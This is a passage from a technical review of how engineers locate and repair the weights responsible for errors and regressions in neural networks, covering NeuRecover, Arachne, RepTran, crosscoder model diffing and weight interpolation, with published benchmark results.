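So the result would be empty about 96% of the time. Real lists overlap more than this, since the gradient and the forward impact both depend on the neuron's activation, but the overlap has to come from a real and fairly strong signal. Using longer lists to avoid an empty result adds chance matches. With 300 weights per list, about one would appear on all three by chance, and with 1,000, about 38 would.

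Excluding weights that also contributed to improvements can leave NeuRecover's list empty, even when a few weights are clearly responsible for the regressions. Suppose the last epoch made a network more likely to answer "dog". It now misclassifies some cats it used to get right and correctly classifies some dogs it used to get wrong, and the same few weights are responsible for both changes. NeuRecover would remove those weights from its list. Such conflicts may be common, because most of the experiments had about as many improvements as regressions. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the last epoch produced an average of 488 regressions and 477 improvements.

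This near balance suggests that many of the 488 images may lie close to the boundary between two classes and that their predicted classes may change from one epoch to the next, in which case the engineer would be looking for the cause of a fluctuation. Yan and colleagues point out that the weights keep moving among solutions with similar error unless engineers gradually reduce the learning rate.

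### Errors that both versions make

Inputs that both checkpoints get wrong aren't regressions, so they give NeuRecover no information. They made up between 59% and 93% of the errors in the nine networks. For the 8-layer traffic sign network, 194 of the 474 test errors (41%) were new since the previous epoch. For VGG19 on the same data, only 399 of 5,831 (7%) were new.

If the network is compared with an older checkpoint, more of its errors might count as regressions, but the weights would also have had more time to change for other reasons. No choice of checkpoint helps with an image that the network has never classified correctly. Tokui and colleagues expect an error to be easier to correct if the network once got the input right. If so, the method works only on the easier errors.

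### Versions whose neurons don't match

Subtracting one set of weights from another makes sense only if each neuron does the same job in both networks. Two checkpoints from one training run largely satisfy this condition, especially if they are one epoch apart, but two separate runs usually don't.

In the small network, suppose another training run produces the same neurons in a different order, with h2 and h3 in each other's places. Each keeps its own incoming weights and bias, so its activation is unchanged, and each also keeps its outgoing weight. A comparison by position finds:

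| | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing weight in the original | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Outgoing weight in the other version | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| Apparent change | 0 | +4 | −4 |

Despite these large differences, both networks give the same margin on every input. Three neurons can be ordered in six ways, and 100 neurons in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways. *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening* describes a network as having exponentially many equivalent versions.

 

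*DeepWeightFlow* (2026) notes that the same freedom also applies to the channels of convolutional networks and the attention heads of transformers, the networks behind most language models.

Researchers can try to put the neurons back in a common order before comparing them. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) introduced three algorithms for this. One, weight matching, measures the similarity of the two sets of weights by multiplying corresponding weights and adding up the products, and looks for the order that gives the largest sum. For the outgoing weights above, the sum is 0 − 4 − 4 = −8 in the given order and 0 + 4 + 4 = 8 after swapping the second and third neurons, so the algorithm would swap them and the apparent changes would disappear. In a deep network, the best order for one layer depends on the order of the neurons in the layers next to it, so the algorithm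 solves one layer at a time and repeats until nothing changes. This gives a good order but not necessarily the best one. *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening* (2026) reviews several later methods, and *DeepWeightFlow* describes an extension to transformers called TransFusion.

Alignment can't remove every false difference. If h2 is a ReLU neuron, rescaling it can halve its outgoing weight without changing any answer, but a comparison would still show a change from −2 to −1. The best available match may also be poor. Two training runs may distribute the computation differently, so that one neuron in the first network corresponds to parts of several in the second, but the algorithm will still pair every neuron with another.

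### What a company found in practice

A team that included several of NeuRecover's creators later described using it at the technology company Fujitsu. The first thing they had to give up was the comparison between versions. Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2023), in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, explain that nobody had recorded the training history. Their simplified tool, NeuRecoverLite, uses only the current network:

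selected weights = (B_failed ∩ F_failed) \ (B_passed ∩ F_passed)

The gradients, forward impacts and search remain, but failing and passing inputs replace regressed and improved ones. On the small network with N = 1, this selects the weight on h2. Lengthening the lists to N = 2 selects nothing, because the weights on h2 and h3 are then at the top of both lists for the passing inputs, and the formula removes them.

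The company's network sorted pictures of cars into seven classes. Nakagawa and colleagues wanted to correct errors on one kind of picture, such as partly hidden cars, without breaking any correct answer. They tried 66 combinations of settings by hand and ran each ten times.

For partly hidden cars, they kept overall accuracy from falling but couldn't avoid regressions on individual pictures. For front and rear views they avoided both, but accuracy rose only slightly. It rose even less when front and rear views were rare in training and became common later. When they allowed no regressions on either the training or the test data, the number of repairs was typically 0 or 1, and some settings left the weights almost unchanged. Even these results are somewhat optimistic, because the published figures come from the runs with the fewest regressions on the test data.

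Unexpectedly, doubling the number of passing pictures in the search from 500 to 1,000 led to more regressions. Nakagawa and colleagues explain that the search scores the share of pictures preserved, so with twice as many pictures, each broken one lowers the score by half as much.

### Comparing features instead of weights

Model diffing compares what two networks represent internally, usually a language model before and after fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). A popular tool for this, the crosscoder, learns a single list of features, called latents, from both models' activations, without needing to match neurons. Each latent has one strength for a given text but two decoder vectors, one for rebuilding each model's activations. If the vector for the original model is close to 0, the latent appears to exist only in the fine-tuned model.

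Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that latents that appear unique to one model often are not. When they compared the small language model Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, a standard crosscoder classified 3,176 latents as unique to the chat model, but most of them failed a test of whether they were really absent from the original.

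The cause lies in how the crosscoder learns. To keep the number of active latents low, the standard version pays a penalty for each one:

penalty = strength × (length of original vector + length of chat vector)

If a concept is present in both models but weaker in the original, the penalty can push the original's vector to 0. The crosscoder can also split a shared concept into two latents, one for each model. With a strength of 1 and vectors of length 1, one shared latent has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. Two separate latents have a total penalty of (1 + 0) + (0 + 1) = 2, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared one. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive latents that pointed in exactly the same direction.

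Their check takes a latent that seems unique to the chat model and computes a ratio for how well it explains the original model's activations. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. They also trained a crosscoder with a different rule, BatchTopK, which limits how many latents can be active and doesn't penalize vector length. Under this rule, splitting a concept across two latents uses two of the limited active slots when one would do. Most of the latents that seemed unique to the chat model in this crosscoder passed the check.

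To test whether the latents mattered, they then added sets of chat latents to the original model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how close its predictions came to those of the real chat model. With BatchTopK, the half of the latents that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap over the first nine words or word fragments they measured, compared with 6% for the other half. With the standard crosscoder, the same ranking did not show which latents mattered. Even all the latents together closed only 59% of the gap over full responses, so they missed much of the difference between the models.

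*Delta-Crosscoder* now presents BatchTopK as part of the standard method, but newer versions of the method still need checking. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes one that finds more of the real differences in a toy model but also more false ones, and its results vary with the random starting point. The paper recommends causal tests to filter out the false differences. It also warns that when a feature is unique to one model, the other may still represent the same concept in another way.

 

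Deciding that a feature belongs to only one model also requires a cutoff. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which compares a model with a narrowly fine-tuned copy, divides the length of a feature's vector in the original model by the sum of its vector lengths in both models. A result near 1 indicates that the feature belongs only to the original model, and a result near 0.5 indicates that both models share it, but many features can fall in between.

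None of these studies were designed to explain regressions, and a real difference between two models may not have caused any errors. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested whether an answer is more likely to regress when the update changes the model's internal representation of the input more. They measured this change in the last layer for three pairs of language models. It helped predict regressions on a set of difficult mathematics problems for two of the pairs, but on easier problems its predictions were close to chance. On multiple-choice questions, the new model's own confidence was the best predictor. Since the amount of internal change predicts regressions so unevenly, it is unlikely to be a reliable way to find the neurons that caused them.

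### Moving part of the way back

An engineer who mainly wants fewer regressions may not need to locate anything. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, mix the old and new values of every weight:

mixed weight = α × old weight + (1 − α) × new weight

Setting α = 0 gives the new network, and α = 1 gives the old one. The engineer chooses α after training by trying several values on held-out data.

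This works on the example where NeuRecover's formula failed. The weight on h1 had fallen from 3 to 0. With α = 0.6, it becomes 1.8, and the margin on F1 and F2 rises from −1.5 to 0.3. Both answers are correct again, although nobody identified h1.

Schumann and colleagues tested the method on a language model that classified news articles, banking questions and requests to a virtual assistant. In each case, new training examples had become available. The table shows the percentage of test inputs that regressed.

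| Data | Trained again from the original language model | Trained further from the old version | Mixed with the old version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant requests | 3.3 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Banking questions | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| News articles | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

Accuracy stayed about the same, apart from a 0.7-point drop on the banking questions, which was within the margin of error. Part of the improvement came from continuing to train the old version instead of starting again, and the rest came from mixing. The method did less well when the update added a new class. In that case, 3.6% of the answers on the news articles regressed with the method, compared with 3.5% without it.

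They also tried a version that keeps a weight closer to its old value if the old network's answers were sensitive to it. This is a mild form of localisation, since it treats some weights as more important than others. It brought little further reduction at their target accuracy, and it was worse on the assistant requests with new examples, at 2.0% against 1.4%.

Mixing fails if the neurons don't match. The original small network and the version that exchanges h2 and h3 give the same answer for every input, but averaging them gives outgoing weights of 0, 0 and 0. The margin is then always 0.5, so the averaged network answers A for every input. Schumann and colleagues saw a less extreme form of this when they mixed the old network with one trained separately, starting from the same original language model. Accuracy collapsed along most of the path between the two networks. They suggest aligning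 the neurons first, but leave this to future work.

Other methods reduce regressions without having to identify the responsible weights, by penalising the new network during training for departing from the old one. In one of Yan and colleagues' experiments, this cut the negative flip rate on ImageNet from 6.44% to 2.35% with almost no loss of accuracy. *Towards regression testing and regression-free update for deep learning systems* (Li, Fan and Liu, 2025) reports a reduction from 1.53% to 0.69% on smaller image collections when only the random seed changed.

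To identify the responsible weights, an engineer with two checkpoints from the same run could restore the old values of half the weights and see whether the regressed inputs become correct. If they do, the engineer can divide that half again. In the Fashion-MNIST network with 79,400 weights, this would find a single responsible weight in about 17 rounds. Unlike NeuRecover's formula, it would test the weights' effect by changing them. If the damage comes from many small changes, though, the search will stop early, at a large group of weights that corrects the errors only when restored together.

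## Does finding the right neurons lead to better repairs?

Most researchers who rank neurons or weights go on to repair the network, and many treat a successful repair as evidence that the ranking was right, reasoning that changing unrelated weights shouldn't correct the error. But a search that can set several weights to any value may well correct an error through weights that didn't cause it, and it can fail even when it starts from the right ones.

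### What a successful repair can prove

For Arachne's repair step, Sohn and colleagues use a search method called differential evolution. It keeps 100 candidate repairs, each a list of new values for the selected weights. To make a new candidate, it takes three existing ones, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and replaces most of the values with:

new value = x₁ + F × (x₂ − x₃)

F is a random number between 0.5 and 1. The new candidate replaces an old one if its fitness is at least as high:

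fitness = sum of scores on passing inputs + α × sum of scores on failing inputs

An input scores 1 if the changed network classifies it correctly and 1/(1 + loss) if it doesn't. Sohn and colleagues normally set α to 10, so each failing input counts as much as ten passing ones.

The highest possible fitness on the small network from earlier sections is 4 + 10 × 2 = 24. Raising the weight on h2 from −2 to −1 achieves this, and so does raising the weight on h3 from 2 to 4. Raising the weight on h1 from 0 to 2 works equally well, even though h1 contributed nothing to the errors. Raising the constant from 0.5 to 2.1 also gives 24, and an engineer could do that without localising anything.

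A repair can fail despite a good localisation if the search for new weights is poor. If the search could raise the weight on h2 by at most 0.5, the margin on F1 and F2 would rise only from −1.5 to −0.5, and both answers would stay wrong. An engineer who judged the localisation by the repair would then wrongly reject h2.

A successful repair is therefore stronger evidence that the localisation was right when the same search rarely succeeds with other weights. Suppose the search corrects an error 90% of the time when it starts from the responsible weights and 60% of the time when it starts from others. A success then multiplies the odds that the localisation was right by only 1.5. If the search succeeded from other weights 3% of the time, a success would multiply the odds by 30.

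### Changing only the selection rule

To measure how much the choice of weights affects repair, researchers have to keep the search, the number of weights and the data fixed, and change only the rule that selects the weights. Sohn and colleagues did this using Arachne to repair ordinary errors in three trained networks. In each of 30 runs, they tried to repair a random tenth of a network's errors. They selected weights using Arachne's own method, by largest loss gradient, or at random. Each rule selected about 12 weights for CIFAR-10, 8 for Fashion-MNIST and 14 for German traffic signs.

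| Data | Selection | Chosen errors repaired | Correct answers broken | Net change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Arachne | 10.8% | 3.1% | −14.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient only | 13.6% | 5.9% | −103.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 1.7% | 0.1% | +9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Arachne | 8.7% | 0.7% | −17.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Gradient only | 9.5% | 0.8% | −20.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random | 5.4% | 0.3% | −6.2 |
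| Traffic signs | Arachne | 13.0% | 0.7% | +7.5 |
| Traffic signs | Gradient only | 10.7% | 0.8% | −8.1 |
| Traffic signs | Random | 0.9% | 0.0% | +4.8 |

(The paper's text gives a break rate of 0.3% for Arachne on CIFAR-10, but only the 3.1% in its table fits the net change.)

The choice of weights clearly matters. Selecting weights with Arachne's method repaired about 6 times as many of the errors chosen for repair as random selection on CIFAR-10 and 14 times as many on traffic signs, but only 1.6 times as many on Fashion-MNIST. CARE and SHARPEN also beat random selection when the search method was held fixed, most clearly on backdoors, but backdoors are behaviours that someone planted.

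Random selection was probably too easy to beat. In the Fashion-MNIST network, 78,400 of the 79,400 weights connect a pixel to a hidden neuron, and only 1,000 feed the output layer. A random selection of eight weights would include one from the output layer in about one run in ten. Some of Arachne's advantage might therefore come from choosing weights in influential layers.

It is harder to say whether Arachne's rule is better than the gradient alone. On CIFAR-10, the gradient repaired more errors but also broke more correct answers. Raising α has the same effect, so a fair comparison would try several values of α with each rule and compare repairs at the same break rate. On traffic signs, Arachne's rule was slightly better on both counts.

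On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, random selection also had a better net effect on accuracy than either of the other rules, because it changed so little.

### Correcting one kind of error

In another experiment, Sohn and colleagues repaired the three most common types of error in each of five image networks and tested the repaired networks on images not used in training or repair. Arachne corrected 61.3% of the targeted errors, compared with 10.2% for Apricot. Apricot is a repair tool that trains extra networks on parts of the training data and moves the faulty network's weights towards those of the networks that answer correctly.

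This is good evidence that Arachne's repairs generalise to new images, but it shows very little about localisation because the two tools differ in almost every way. Apricot was designed to raise overall accuracy, so Sohn and colleagues had to adapt it to target one error. To save time, they also cut its additional training from 20 epochs to 5. Apricot changed nothing in two of the three CIFAR-10 networks, which explains much of the gap. On Fashion-MNIST and traffic signs, the two tools performed similarly for most errors. On the third CIFAR-10 network, repairing the most common error raised test accuracy from 76.4% to 78.7% with Apricot but lowered it to 74.4% with Arachne.

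In the same experiment, Sohn and colleagues used gradient descent to train only the weights that Arachne had selected. This almost never changed the number of targeted errors. The localisation was the same, so Arachne's success must have depended heavily on its search method, differential evolution. Sohn and colleagues suggest that gradient descent gets stuck because the loss changes unevenly with these few weights, whereas differential evolution can jump across the uneven parts.

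Arachne seems to correct cats misclassified as dogs largely by making the network favour cats in general. With α = 10, its repair of this error raised accuracy on cats by 40 percentage points and lowered accuracy on dogs by 37. With α = 1, accuracy rose by 5.7 points on cats and fell by 3.8 on dogs. Adding a constant to the "cat" score would have a similar effect, but Sohn and colleagues didn't try this baseline. Without it, we can't tell whether the selected weights are specifically related to the cats that the network got wrong.

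Sohn and colleagues also repaired a gender classifier that made more mistakes on women than on men. On test images, its error rate for women fell from 13.2% to 11.5%, but its error rate for men rose from 2.7% to 5.6%. The collection contains more than three times as many men as women, so the repair added more errors than it removed. They accept this and argue that an engineer may need to rebalance a network quickly even if it becomes less accurate.

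### Sixteen repair methods on the same networks

The best current evidence on whether repairing selected neurons is worthwhile comes from a comparison that You and colleagues published in December 2025. They wanted to know why companies rarely use repair methods. Engineers in an earlier interview study had said they didn't trust results from inconsistent experiments and worried about side effects. Some researchers had used part of the test data to make their repairs.

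You et al. tested 16 methods on five image networks, from an 8-layer network for handwritten digits to the 249-layer DenseNet121 for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They used separate images to make the repair, choose the best version and measure the result, and ran each method three times. Six of the methods retrain or fine-tune the whole network, two others repair layers, and the remaining eight repair selected neurons or weights.

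Four of the eight repair methods are Arachne, CARE, NeuRecover and INNER. Of the other four, I-REPAIR uses gradients to find weights that matter more to failing inputs than to passing ones, then trains those weights with backpropagation. DISTRREP localises each kind of misclassification separately and merges the repairs, giving priority to dangerous mistakes. GenMuNN scores weights with a spectrum-based method and makes random changes to the suspicious ones. VeRe estimates how much repairing each neuron would help and uses formal verification to guide the repair.

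The table gives the average results. The accuracy change is relative to the original accuracy, and the last column is the share of all test answers that went from right to wrong.

| What the method repairs | Change in accuracy | Errors repaired | Answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | +0.17% | 14.82% | 1.94% |
| Layers | −0.50% | 5.99% | 0.94% |
| Selected neurons or weights | −1.01% | 7.32% | 1.72% |

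Whole-network methods repaired about twice as many errors as neuron-level methods and broke only slightly more answers. In 11 of 63 combinations of method and network, the repair corrected more than 5% of the errors without reducing accuracy, and ten of those repairs changed the whole network.

But these averages leave out the worst failures. In five combinations, a whole-network method reduced accuracy by more than 10%, and You and colleagues classified the network as corrupted and excluded it. No neuron-level method caused such a large drop. Counting each of the five as a loss of just 10% would lower the whole-network average from +0.17% to about −1.5%, below the neuron-level average. Excluding these cases makes some sense, because an engineer would notice such a drop on validation images and discard the repair, but it makes whole-network repair look more reliable in the table than it is.

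### Arachne and I-REPAIR in the comparison

In the comparison, Arachne introduced nearly as many errors as it fixed. The counts below follow from the percentages that You and colleagues report for four of the networks.

| Network and data | Errors before repair | Errors repaired | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5, handwritten digits | 105 | 13 | 21 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 689 | 37 | 38 |
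| ResNet18, CIFAR-10S | 3,446 | 148 | 163 |
| DenseNet121, ImageNet | 7,075 | 24 | 28 |

(CIFAR-10S is a version of CIFAR-10 that mixes colour and grey images.)

The share of errors repaired falls from 12.7% on the smallest network to 0.3% on the largest. You and colleagues conclude that current methods suit small networks better, and they saw a similar decline with Apricot. For Arachne, the variety of errors may matter as much as network size. Thousands of mistakes spread over 1,000 classes probably have many causes, and a repair that changes a dozen or so weights can't address them all. The benchmark also measures repair of all errors at once, while Arachne's creators designed it to correct one kind of error.

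I-REPAIR also selects weights by comparing gradients on failing and passing inputs, but its results were very different. On CIFAR-10, it corrected about 135 of the 689 errors and broke about 368 correct answers. You et al. attribute this to its aggressive training of the selected weights. Yet when Sohn et al. trained only the selected weights in their experiment, almost nothing changed. The same general approach can therefore have almost no effect or do a lot of damage, depending on details such as the learning rate and the number of weights.

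Neuron-level methods that avoided damage mostly did so by changing very little. GenMuNN and VeRe never reduced accuracy, but GenMuNN corrected no errors on four of the five networks. VeRe worked on only one network, where it corrected about 0.5% of the errors. NeuRecover couldn't run on CIFAR-10S because the two versions of the network differed too little to identify faulty neurons.

These results don't show whether the eight methods found the right neurons, because You and colleagues compared only complete tools. They do show that the localisation available to engineers today doesn't make up for the limits of repairing only a few weights.

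### Effects on robustness and fairness

You and colleagues also measured how easily an attacker could fool the repaired networks with slightly altered images. Arachne made the attacks more successful on all five networks, though never by more than 5% of the original rate. You and colleagues suspect that it overfits the failing inputs that guide the search. I-REPAIR made attacks on the CIFAR-10 network about 22% less successful, while INNER made attacks 23% more successful on handwritten digits. The largest improvements came from Apricot and Editable Training, which changes how the network trains so that later corrections are easier. On handwritten digits, Apricot reduced the attacks' success by about 70% and Editable Training by about 80%.

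Their fairness measure compares the network's confidence for two groups, such as people of different races, and 0 means no difference. On a face classifier, INNER reduced the gap from 0.0202 to 0.0134, while Arachne raised it to 0.0225 and 3M-DNN, a layer-level method, raised it to 0.0291. The original gap was small, so even INNER's 34% reduction is a small change in absolute terms.

No method was best on every measure. You et al. reduced the side effects of repair, without improving the repair itself, by running the original and repaired networks together and combining their answers, for example by averaging their confidence in each class. In the case they describe in detail, this reduced the harm to fairness, robustness and previously correct answers while keeping accuracy fairly high. They acknowledge that it doesn't address the causes of the side effects.

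### Which answers a repair changes

The original network's confidence predicts fairly well which answers a repair will fix or break. Ishimoto, Matsui and colleagues (2023), in *An Initial Analysis of Repair and Side-effect Prediction for Neural Networks*, examined nine Arachne repairs, covering the three most common types of error in each of three networks. For every test image, they recorded four numbers from the unrepaired network: the loss, the probability of the correct class, the gap between the two highest probabilities, and the entropy, which is higher when the network spreads its probability over more classes.

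Arachne rarely corrected errors that the network had been confident about. The errors it did correct tended to have a small gap between the top two classes and a fairly high probability for the correct class. Arachne was more likely to break correct answers if the network had been unsure of them.

Ishimoto and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to predict these outcomes from the four numbers. The area under the ROC curve averaged 0.931 for predicting which correct answers Arachne would break and 0.768 for predicting which errors it would correct, where 0.5 is chance. These figures may be slightly optimistic because the data combines three repairs of each network, so the same image, with the same four numbers, can appear in both the training and test data. The data also covers only repairs by Arachne.

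The researchers balanced the data by discarding examples from the larger groups. This left 402 corrected errors and 580 broken answers, each group matched by an equal number of unchanged answers. If they kept every example from the smaller groups, the nine repairs broke more answers than they corrected.

The classifiers had no information about which weights Arachne selected, but they still predicted its side effects well. This suggests that a repair mostly moves the boundary between classes and changes the answers nearest to it. Repair rates therefore depend partly on which errors a researcher chooses. A method tested on many borderline errors will look better than one tested on confident mistakes, even if its localisation is worse.

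Some errors may have no responsible weights. Sohn and colleagues used Arachne to repair a network that labels the sentiment of airline tweets. Arachne mostly corrected errors on tweets where human labellers had been confident of the right answer, and the labellers had been less sure about the tweets that stayed wrong. Sohn and colleagues take this as a sign that Arachne corrects the errors most worth correcting.

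### Repeating the localisation during the search

Arachne ranks the weights once, before the search begins. But every change to the weights alters the activations and gradients used to rank them, so a tool could update its selection as the repair progresses.

This would make no difference in the small network. The weight on h2 ranks first on both of Arachne's scores until its size has fallen from 2 to about 0.27, but both errors disappear once it falls below 1.25. Updating seems more promising when errors have several causes. Once a repair has corrected the errors from one cause, the remaining failing inputs should indicate the others more clearly.

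Evidence of a benefit is hard to find. *Adaptive Search-based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Li Calsi, Duran and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that You and colleagues list as ADREP, but the December 2025 comparison doesn't test it. The comparison does test DISTRREP, a related method that localises each kind of error separately. DISTRREP was in the lowest group for accuracy, perhaps because its separate repairs interfered with one another when merged.

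A tool that keeps updating its selection can change more weights in total, and it could do better for that reason alone, even if the updated rankings were no more accurate. A fair test would compare it with a search that switches to new random weights just as often.

### When is localisation worth the effort?

Localisation makes the search for a repair much smaller. Tokui and colleagues explain that particle swarm optimisation, the method NeuRecover uses, needs a lot of computation when there are tens of thousands of weights. Sohn and colleagues chose a population of 100 candidates for Arachne because earlier research had found that enough for problems with fewer than 30 unknowns, and Arachne usually selects fewer than 30 weights. But these limits come from the search methods, and an engineer who fine-tunes the whole network with backpropagation doesn't need to select a few weights first.

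A small repair can also be faster than repairing the whole network, but it isn't always. In the experiments by Sohn and colleagues, Arachne took between 2 and 23 minutes to correct one kind of error, while Apricot, which repairs the whole network, took between about 1.5 and 9.5 hours. On the CIFAR-10 network that You and colleagues used, a whole-network fine-tuning method called FSGMix took 13 minutes and Arachne took 19. On ImageNet, Arachne took less than 8 hours and FSGMix more than 25, but Arachne corrected hardly any errors.

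There is only weak evidence that changing fewer weights disturbs less of what the network already does well. In the experiment by Sohn and colleagues, changing about 12 weights broke roughly 220 correct answers on CIFAR-10. In the comparison by You and colleagues, Arachne broke an average of 0.6% of answers per network, calculated from the individual results (the paper's text gives 0.48%). DeepRepair, which fine-tunes the whole network on images altered to resemble the failures, broke 0.48%. On handwritten digits, DeepRepair also corrected 22.5% of the errors, compared with Arachne's 12.7%. The size of the changes to the network's behaviour seems to matter more than the number of weights changed.

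An engineer can inspect a list of a dozen weights and undo the repair by restoring the old values, which could be useful in a company that has to document every change. But neither Sohn and colleagues nor You and colleagues tested whether such a list helps anyone understand an error, and a weight from the middle of a network means little without some idea of what the neurons it connects respond to.

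The case for localisation is strongest when an engineer must correct one dangerous mistake quickly, has few new images, and can accept new errors elsewhere. Arachne can work with the data already available, while DeepRepair and FSGMix need extra data. For general accuracy, current evidence favours fine-tuning, provided the engineer checks that accuracy has not collapsed. Retraining also corrected more errors than NeuRecover in all nine networks trained for ten epochs.

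For a single kind of error, the comparison with fine-tuning is still incomplete. Researchers would need to fine-tune the whole network on the same failing inputs, penalise it for changing answers that were already correct, and give Arachne the same amount of time. They should also test more varied networks, since all five in the December 2025 comparison classify images and none is a transformer. Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) note in *RepTran* that most repair methods ignore the structures specific to transformers.

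## Do these methods work on transformers and language models?

Most of the networks in earlier sections are fairly small image classifiers. Transformers, the networks behind language models and many newer image classifiers, also have neurons and weights, so engineers can compute the same scores for them. But the scores are harder to interpret, because a transformer often has many places where a change would correct an answer.

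### The parts of a transformer

A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are words or word fragments in a language model and small square patches in an image model. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream. The network consists of a series of blocks, each with two parts that read from the stream and add their results to it. The first part, attention, moves information between tokens. The second, the feed-forward network (FFN), processes each token separately:

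FFN(z) = W_aft · f(W_bef · z + b_bef) + b_aft

Here z is the input from the stream, f is the activation function, W_bef holds the incoming weights of a layer of hidden neurons, and W_aft holds their outgoing weights.

After the last block, the network turns the stream into one score per class, or per possible next token. Apart from a final rescaling, each score is a sum of the blocks' contributions, much as the small network's margin is a sum of contributions from h1, h2 and h3. Several blocks can therefore raise the same score, and a later block can cancel what an earlier one added.

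### How RepTran scores neurons and weights

RepTran, the tool that Ishimoto and colleagues published in July 2026, adapts Arachne to the FFNs of transformers. It first scores each hidden neuron by multiplying two numbers, each rescaled to between 0 and 1:

neuron score = VDiff × MisAct

MisAct is the neuron's mean activation on the failing inputs. VDiff measures how differently the neuron varies on passing and failing inputs. For each set of inputs, RepTran adds up the neuron's variance and the absolute values of its covariances with all the other hidden neurons. VDiff is the absolute difference between the two totals.

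In the small network, h1 is always 0 on passing inputs and 1 on failing ones. It doesn't vary within either set, so its VDiff is 0, even though it is active exactly when the network fails. h2 and h3 vary equally on the passing inputs and not at all on the failing ones, so they tie on VDiff. h2 ranks first because its mean activation on the failing inputs is 2, compared with 1 for h3.

RepTran then takes each weight's forward impact and loss gradient, the two parts of Arachne's bidirectional score, and multiplies each by the score of the hidden neuron that the weight connects to. It averages the two products and selects the weights with the highest averages. Unlike Arachne's Pareto front, this lets an engineer choose how many weights to repair. The search for new values again uses differential evolution.

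Ishimoto and colleagues searched only the FFN in the last of 12 blocks. This FFN has about 4.7 million weights, and they usually selected 472 of them. They chose this block because earlier work had done so and because its neurons had the highest average scores. These reasons don't show that the errors arise there.

### Results on 18 groups of errors

They tested RepTran on a vision transformer that classified CIFAR-100 (100 classes) with 91.2% accuracy and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) with 86.3%. For each dataset, they selected nine groups of errors: the three most common confusions between two classes, the false positives of three classes, and the missed images of three classes. Each group had 14 to 56 failing images for repair and a separate 8 to 42 for testing. The table gives averages over all 18 groups.

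| Selection | Weights | Targeted errors repaired | Correct answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepTran | 472 | 74.7% | 1.5% |
| Arachne | 11 on average | 17.1% | 0.2% |
| Random | 472 | 8.3% | 0.2% |
| Random | 11 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The random weights came from the same FFN, so RepTran's advantage over them can't be due to choosing a more influential layer. This makes the baseline fairer than the one in Arachne's original experiments. The baseline also shows how much the number of weights matters, since 472 random weights repaired nearly half as many errors as the 11 that Arachne chose. The table's comparison of RepTran and Arachne is therefore weak evidence of which method ranks weights better.

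A variant called ArachneW makes that comparison possible by selecting as many weights as RepTran does. It ranks weights by the average of their forward impact and gradient. Ishimoto and colleagues combined the repair rate and the share of correct answers preserved into one score between 0 and 1. With 472 weights, RepTran scored 0.914 on CIFAR-100, ArachneW 0.908 and random selection 0.141. On Tiny-ImageNet, the scores were 0.814, 0.811 and 0.189. RepTran repaired significantly more errors than ArachneW in only one of eight comparisons, on CIFAR-100 with 11 weights.

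Arachne's two scores help to choose weights in a transformer, but the new neuron score adds little unless the repair can change only a few weights. The variance part of that score seems especially weak. Removing it made no significant difference to the repair rate on either dataset, perhaps because a few dozen images are too few to estimate how 3,072 neurons vary together.

RepTran and ArachneW also chose mostly different weights, with a median Jaccard index of 0.13. So the success of either set is weak evidence that its weights caused the errors.

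Even these low break rates amount to many broken answers. For the most common confusion in CIFAR-100, RepTran corrected 20 of 21 test errors and broke about 80 correct answers. In its worst case, on Tiny-ImageNet, it corrected about 12 errors and broke almost 500 correct answers.

RepTran repaired 89% of the errors in which the network missed images of one particular class, but only 48% of those in which it wrongly assigned images to one particular class. Raising a single class's score can correct all the missed images, whereas the wrongly assigned images belong to many different classes. As with Arachne's repair of cats misclassified as dogs, much of the success may come from making the network favour a class in general.

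Fine-tuning the whole FFN did at least as well as RepTran in most cases. Ishimoto and colleagues compared RepTran with PRoViT, a method from *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur, 2024). One version of PRoViT trains the last FFN until the model correctly classifies every failing image in the repair set. This version repaired more test errors than RepTran in 15 of the 18 groups and broke fewer correct answers in 10. In 17 groups it took at most 3% of RepTran's time. Its average break rate was 20% higher than RepTran's, but two bad cases account for nearly all of the difference. Ishimoto and colleagues attribute its speed to overfitting, although the repair and break rates were measured on images that neither method used for repair.

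### Three similar tools from language model research

Researchers who study how language models work have developed similar tools largely independently. They usually look for the parts of a model that produce correct answers, such as factual statements, rather than errors.

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) describes a method for finding the FFN neurons that help a model to recall a fact. The method raises one neuron's activation gradually from 0 to its actual value a, and averages the gradient of the correct answer's probability P along the way:

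score = a × average of ∂P/∂(activation) between 0 and a

Neurons that score above a threshold count as knowledge neurons. The score comes from a gradient method that averages gradients along a path, the usual remedy for saturated neurons. Because only one neuron's value changes along the path, the exact score equals P with the neuron at its actual value minus P with the neuron at 0, which is the same number a causal method would get by silencing the neuron. Both methods therefore give a score close to 0 to a neuron whose work another neuron duplicates.

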